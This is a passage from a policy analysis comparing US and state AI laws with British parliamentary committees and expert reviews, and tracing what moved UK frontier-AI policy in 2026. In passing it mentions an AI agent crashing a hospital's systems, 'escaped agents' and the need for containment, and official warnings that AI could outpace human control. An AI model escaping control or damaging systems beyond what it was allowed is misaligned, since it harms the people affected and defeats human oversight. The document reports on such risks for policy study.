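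President Trump argues that the companies can regulate themselves and that existing law covers the rest. "We automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", he said on 29 September, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. That day he and six company leaders signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Hacking is already a crime, but investigators usually act after the damage is done.

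Johnson is concerned about China, and says in The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* that "we'll lose the race" should Congress "hyper-regulate" AI. This is a serious objection to a moratorium or slow approvals, but a much weaker one to a duty to report incidents, which would take up little of a large company's time.

Hawley now emphasises liability, although he helped to write the licensing framework. At a hearing on 30 September, he said that people who make a product recklessly should pay for the harm it causes, and that AI companies should not write their own rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Courts could apply a liability law without a new agency staffed by engineers. The law would work well for a hospital whose systems an AI agent had crashed, provided somebody could trace the agent, but badly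 for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

Industry groups want Congress to pass one set of rules and stop states from adding their own, a step known as pre-emption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It is less convincing than the practical concern that a start-up selling in every state may have to follow dozens of contradictory laws.

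### What the states enacted

State legislatures passed 131 AI laws in 2025, by the CCIA's count. Many deal with specific uses of AI, such as companion chatbots, and a few cover frontier developers. California and New York legislated first, and Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. He said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but were unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

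*Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) explains that the Illinois law requires independent third parties to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year. The law applies only to frontier AI that earns more than $500 million a year, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*. It is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

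An outside auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it said it would, but a developer may release several models between audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Mother Jones that state laws largely require companies to write a safety plan and follow it. A company with a weak plan can therefore pass an audit by following it.

The law was still in place in late 2026, but the federal government could yet override it. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The department has since intervened once, in April 2026, when it joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on AI in hiring and other important decisions, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*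 (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason, because the governor had expressed doubts when he signed the original.

Congress may be a bigger threat to Illinois's audit requirement than the courts. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. In November 2026 its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a version that would leave stricter state laws in place. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, so the bill may lose some Republican votes if it protects the Illinois law.

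### Power and deadlock

A British select committee can agree on a regulator more easily, partly because its agreement has no automatic effect. The BIST Committee did not have to find 60 votes or decide which local laws to override. It has to persuade ministers, who normally control a majority in the Commons and could pass a bill within a year or two if they wanted one.

Congress has more power than a British committee, but that power can be blocked in more ways. The new Democratic majorities will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats would therefore need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

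Congress has sometimes acted like an advisory body. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it. The Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Congress had done little to follow up. Democratic senator John Hickenlooper now wants a select committee on AI to bring the work together. Cruz replied that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

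Lau and colleagues describe how some Democrats who are about to chair committees also lobbied against a similar panel in the House to protect their own jurisdictions. When Britain's old science committee lost responsibility for AI, it lost a subject to investigate, but an American chair would also lose the chance to write the law. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), senators had still not decided in early December, a month before the new Congress was due to meet, whether to create the committee.

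## Do parliamentary inquiries change AI policy more than expert reviews do?

So far, governments have accepted more of the AI recommendations from expert reviews than of those from parliamentary committees, and have accepted them faster. Much of this difference arises because the government that commissions a review chooses the question and often the experts, and it rarely asks about something it does not want to do. The clearest case of influence is in California, where an expert group's report helped shape a law that a state senator was already writing. British policy moved in autumn 2026 for several reasons, and neither kind of inquiry was clearly the main reason.

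### What researchers count

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London published the best-known study of House of Commons select committees in 2013. The study covered seven departmental committees from 1997 to 2010 and included interviews with more than 50 people in Parliament and government. Benton and Russell sorted the committees' recommendations by the action each called for, the size of the change, and whether it concerned a flagship government policy. They then looked at how the government replied and what it did afterwards.

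The Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees* found that governments accepted around 40% of committee recommendations and implemented a similar proportion. Recommendations for small changes did better, but around a third of those for significant changes also succeeded. This is a good record, given that committees cannot order ministers to act. The study estimated that all the committees together made about 1,450 recommendations a year to central government, so a 40% rate would mean about 580 acceptances a year.

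The two 40% figures may describe different recommendations. A government can accept a proposal and then do nothing, as Labour did after agreeing in January 2025 to put AISI into law. It can also reject a proposal and adopt it years later. The figures also predate a 2010 change that let MPs elect committee chairs by secret ballot, a choice party whips had previously made, so today's committees may do better or worse.

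Benton and Russell also found seven kinds of influence that do not appear in a count of recommendations. Committees contribute to public debate, gather evidence in one place, draw ministers' attention to neglected issues, improve communication within and between departments, hold people to account and expose mistakes. The seventh is fear of being questioned, which may lead officials to drop a weak policy before a committee asks about it. This could be the most important of the seven, but it is the hardest to observe because a policy dropped this way leaves no recommendation or public change of policy to count.

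The Institute for Government later studied the Defence and Home Affairs committees and the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, using more than forty interviews. It advised committees to spend more time on their "softer" sources of influence. It also noted that a government gains little from an evaluation that credits a committee with an improvement. Because a government does gain from crediting a review it commissioned itself, its public thanks are a biased guide to which kind of inquiry works.

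The banking commission's success owed a lot to timing. MPs and peers set it up in 2012, after banks had rigged interest rates, and the government already had a banking bill under way. Within months of the final report, ministers had added several of its proposals to the bill, including a criminal offence for senior bankers whose reckless decisions make a bank fail. When the JCHR reported in September 2026, there was no government AI bill to which ministers could add its proposals.

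Caygill has extended Benton and Russell's work to post-legislative scrutiny, in which committees of both Houses examine how a law has worked in practice. Parliament cannot do this for frontier AI until it passes a law.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

An acceptance rate gives every recommendation the same weight. The JCHR made 20 recommendations to the government. If ministers accepted 12 minor ones, such as holding consultations, but rejected the AI Bill and the regulator, the acceptance rate would be 60%. That is well above the average in Benton and Russell's study, even though the committee would not have got what it mainly wanted.

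About 40% of the recommendations in the study asked for a small change or for existing policy to continue. A government can do nothing and still "implement" a recommendation to continue existing policy. A committee could therefore raise its implementation rate by asking for things ministers had already announced. Even easy recommendations can fail, however. The short AI bill that SITC proposed in 2023 came close to repeating what ministers had already announced, but they did not introduce it.

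Another problem is that a government may have its own reasons for doing what a committee suggested, sometimes years later. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the Lords committee on AI suggested in 2018 that the UK host a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Britain hosted one at Bletchley Park in 2023, but ChatGPT is a much more likely cause than a five-year-old report. Counting the summit as a late success for the committee would be generous, because the peers had in mind the ethical use of AI, while Rishi Sunak's summit was about extreme risks from frontier models, which the committee had thought less pressing than more mundane problems.

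Counting committee recommendations can also credit a committee with an idea that began elsewhere. In July 2025 Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible regulator, guided by broad principles, to oversee the development of the most advanced AI. The BIST Committee proposed something similar sixteen months later. If ministers ever create such a body, the count would credit the committee, although academics, think tanks and campaigners had argued for a frontier regulator for years.

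### Three expert reviews

Three reviews published in 2025 came from governments that had to decide how much to regulate AI.

| | AI Opportunities Action Plan (UK) | Working group on frontier models (California) | Productivity Commission's inquiry (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Peter Kyle, the science secretary, in July 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom, in September 2024 | Jim Chalmers, the treasurer, in December 2024 |
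| Who wrote it | Matt Clifford, a technology investor | Academics led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes | A permanent advisory body with its own statute |
| The question | How AI could help the economy and public services | How to govern frontier models | How data and digital technology could raise productivity |
| Published | January 2025 | Draft in March 2025; final report in June | Interim report in August 2025; final report in December |
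| What followed | Ministers took up all 50 recommendations the same day | The SB 53 law, in September 2025 | A national plan that relied on existing laws, in December 2025 |

On acceptance alone, Clifford's plan did far better than any select committee. A year later, ministers counted 38 of the 50 actions (76%) as complete. But the government was assessing its own progress, and many of the actions suited it. Kyle had asked for ways to increase growth, and the plan offered more computing power, special zones for data centres and wider use of AI in public services. Kyle also wrote the introduction. The government could not have answered all 50 recommendations on the day of publication without seeing them beforehand, so ministers had a chance to object in private to anything they disliked.

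The plan probably changed some decisions. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved about £1.3 billion of spending on computing, including a very large supercomputer in Edinburgh. Clifford recommended increasing public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, and in June 2025 ministers revived the Edinburgh project. A reversal is better evidence of influence than agreement to do something the government already planned, although universities and Scottish politicians had also campaigned for the supercomputer.

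On regulation, the plan included little about the most powerful models beyond continued support for AISI. It recommended that regulators gain more AI expertise and report each year on how they had helped AI-driven growth in their sectors. In January 2026, ministers wrote to 19 regulators asking how they would enable safe innovation, a request that closely fits this advice. The plan did not recommend for or against a frontier regulator, because Kyle had not asked for a recommendation on this.

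### From a veto to SB 53

California's working group grew out of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Newsom said he would work with experts on a better approach. One of the experts he chose, Fei-Fei Li, had publicly criticised the bill and founded an AI company, so she was not a neutral outsider.

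The group neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It recommended more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents and checks by independent third parties. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, that protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing facility. In July 2025, a few weeks after the group's final report, he amended it to require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

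The law took effect in January 2026. In *United States*, Tam summarises the main duties of large developers as publishing their safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents. The full duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They normally have 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

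There is good evidence that the report influenced the law. Wiener and Newsom both said that SB 53 built on it, and soon after the report came out, the text of the bill changed in the direction the group had recommended. Their statements alone would be weaker evidence because both had reasons to praise the report. Newsom had commissioned it, and Wiener needed Newsom's signature.

The group did not get independent audits. The July version of the bill would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September, so California's law depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Illinois later adopted the idea, and Tam says its audits will begin in 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which Cuéllar co-wrote, says that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

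The experts behind SB 53 gave Governor Newsom, who was sceptical, a version of regulation he could accept, but their advice became law only because Wiener, a legislator, had a bill to put it in. Without that bill, Newsom could have praised the experts' report and done nothing more. Britain's JCHR had an equally detailed proposal, and its chair has introduced his own bill on superintelligence, but a private member's bill in Westminster is far less likely to pass than SB 53 was.

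### The Productivity Commission's short success

Australia's Productivity Commission is more independent than the other two groups because it is a permanent body with commissioners on fixed terms, but the treasurer still set its question, which was about productivity. The Commission estimated in its interim report that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It advised the government to pause its plans for mandatory guardrails until the government had looked for gaps in existing law. A body asked mainly about safety might have wanted the guardrails in place during that search.

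Four months later the government published a national plan without the guardrails, the opposite of what a Senate committee had recommended in 2024. Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails, had lost his post in May 2025, before the interim report, and his successors were already less keen on new AI laws. The economists appear to have had more influence than the senators, but the commission may have given the new ministers a respectable reason for something they already wanted to do.

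The commission had less influence where ministers faced organised opposition. Its interim report had raised the possibility of letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work without permission. Writers and musicians objected, and in October the government ruled it out. By July 2026 the government had also dropped its preference for existing laws and promised mandatory standards, so the commission's advice on regulation matched government policy for only about seven months.

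### How the two kinds of inquiry compare

Select committees are more independent than expert reviewers in the most important respect, because they can ask questions the government would prefer to avoid. No minister asked the BIST Committee whether Britain needed a power to halt AI training. A committee has its own biases, since its members belong to parties and its chair may want publicity, but ministers cannot narrow its terms of reference. An honest expert reviewer can still produce a report that suits the government if the question they are given omits the issues it wants to avoid.

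Expert reviewers usually have better access to information than parliamentary committees. Companies and officials can speak to them in confidence, and a reviewer with technical knowledge can tell a good answer from a poor one. A committee takes most of its evidence in public, where OpenAI will not describe an unreleased model in detail. But when companies give evidence to a review in private, readers cannot see which of them influenced the result.

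Neither parliamentary inquiries nor expert reviews are always faster at producing a report. Clifford took about six months, including the wait for publication, and the California group took about nine. The JCHR took fourteen months, but the BIST Committee published its report just over five weeks after opening its inquiry. The two kinds differ more in how quickly governments reply. Clifford received a reply on the day his report was published, and Australian ministers accepted their own agencies' rapid review just as quickly in November 2026. The JCHR had received no reply by December, three months after it reported.

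Committees are better than expert reviews at attracting attention. Civil Service World's *The increasing importance of Parliamentary select committees* reports that press mentions of the Home Affairs Committee rose from 302 in 2010 to 2,033 in 2012, and that mentions of all committees rose to between two and a half and three times their 2010 level within four years. Attention can embarrass a minister into acting, but it can also tempt members to chase the latest scandal, which the Nuffield Foundation's summary calls "ambulance chasing". A technical report on computing capacity is unlikely to embarrass a minister, but it does not need to if the minister already agrees with it.

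Follow-up depends more on the people than on the type of inquiry. Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI when his plan came out, so for some months he could press departments from within government. Most expert groups disband after reporting and have no right to ask what happened to their recommendations. A select committee can summon officials again, and the BIST Committee has promised to do so. But committees often neglect follow-up, and Benton and Russell thought they could do much more to track their past recommendations.

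The Commons health committee has combined parliamentary and expert scrutiny. *Enhancing the Scrutiny Role of Select Committees* (Peckham, Dacre and colleagues, 2022) describes an independent panel of experts that the committee set up to rate the quality of the government's commitments and its progress in meeting them, much as inspectors rate hospitals. A similar panel on AI would let MPs choose the questions and use experts' knowledge to answer them. It could check whether the 38 actions that ministers counted as complete really are, and whether they were worth doing.

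### What moved British policy in 2026

British policy changed in two steps in the autumn, possibly for different reasons. On 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover. The first step came within about two weeks, when ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their systems. It has no force until Parliament passes the bill, and it does not create the regulator that either committee wanted, but it goes well beyond the powers over chatbots that ministers took earlier in the year. The second step came on 30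 November, when Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and his plan for a G20 agreement.

The BIST Committee's report came out on 18 November, too late to have caused the October clause. The cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter to Burnham came later still, in late November. The committee's hearing on 13 October may have hurried ministers, and that morning *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported new pledges from the minister. But lawyers usually need weeks to draft a clause of this kind, so the work had probably begun before the hearing.

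The attack on Hugging Face in July and the release of Mythos 5.1 in September without British testing most likely prompted the clause. Its content fits the September episode especially well, because ministers asked for the power to inspect and test foreign companies' systems, which AISI had lacked when Anthropic refused. If they had been thinking only about escaped agents, they might have started with rules on containment.

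Members of both Houses may also have had some influence through amendments. Before the government tabled its clause, Alex Sobel, who chairs the JCHR, had proposed adding emergency shutdown powers to the same bill. Ministers often respond to amendments by writing a version they can accept. If that happened here, Sobel had more effect by proposing an amendment as an ordinary MP than his committee did with its 59-point report, though the report may have made colleagues more willing to support him.

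The developers' calls for rules made it easier for ministers to act. In July the AI minister had worried that Britain might lose the companies' cooperation if it made access a legal requirement. By mid-October OpenAI and Anthropic had both told MPs that some rules should be compulsory, which made that worry harder to justify. But their most detailed proposals were for the US. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei asked for the US government to have the power to halt a model's development temporarily. He also wanted Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. A British minister could borrow these ideas, but they came too late to have influenced the October clause.

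AISI's advice is harder to assess because most of it is private. The exception is a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote on 29 November, which the prime minister's office published the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. It is difficult for a prime minister to dismiss such a warning from the government's own testers. The letter is in effect a very short expert review, and Burnham took a public position on it within a day.

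Other official bodies issued warnings at about the same time. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. The Bank of England had also warned about the risks from frontier models, and its governor wanted more international cooperation on testing them.

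Commentators thought that a few days in late November changed Burnham's priorities. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. It also quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought that only the attack on the department and the letter got Burnham "truly exercised". These are outsiders' impressions, but they fit the dates. They also make the change of prime minister a less likely explanation, since Burnham had been in office for four months before he made AI a priority.

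Public opinion alone cannot explain the timing. The Ada Lovelace Institute found very strong support for an independent regulator in 2025, but ministers did not create one. People seem to have cared more about the issue since then. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July, according to The Straits Times. Voters who mildly favour a regulator put little pressure on a government, but the pressure grows when a cyber-attack takes a benefits department's services offline.

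The Liaison Committee hearing on 30 November gave Burnham an occasion to announce his position on AI. The members did not force the announcement, since his office had already briefed journalists on his main lines. But a hearing with the prime minister has a fixed date, and his staff have to decide beforehand what he will say. With an unexplained attack in the news and AISI's letter a day old, he could hardly have appeared before the chairs of the Commons committees without a position. Without the hearing, he might have taken the same position a few weeks later, and AISI's letter might have stayed private for longer.
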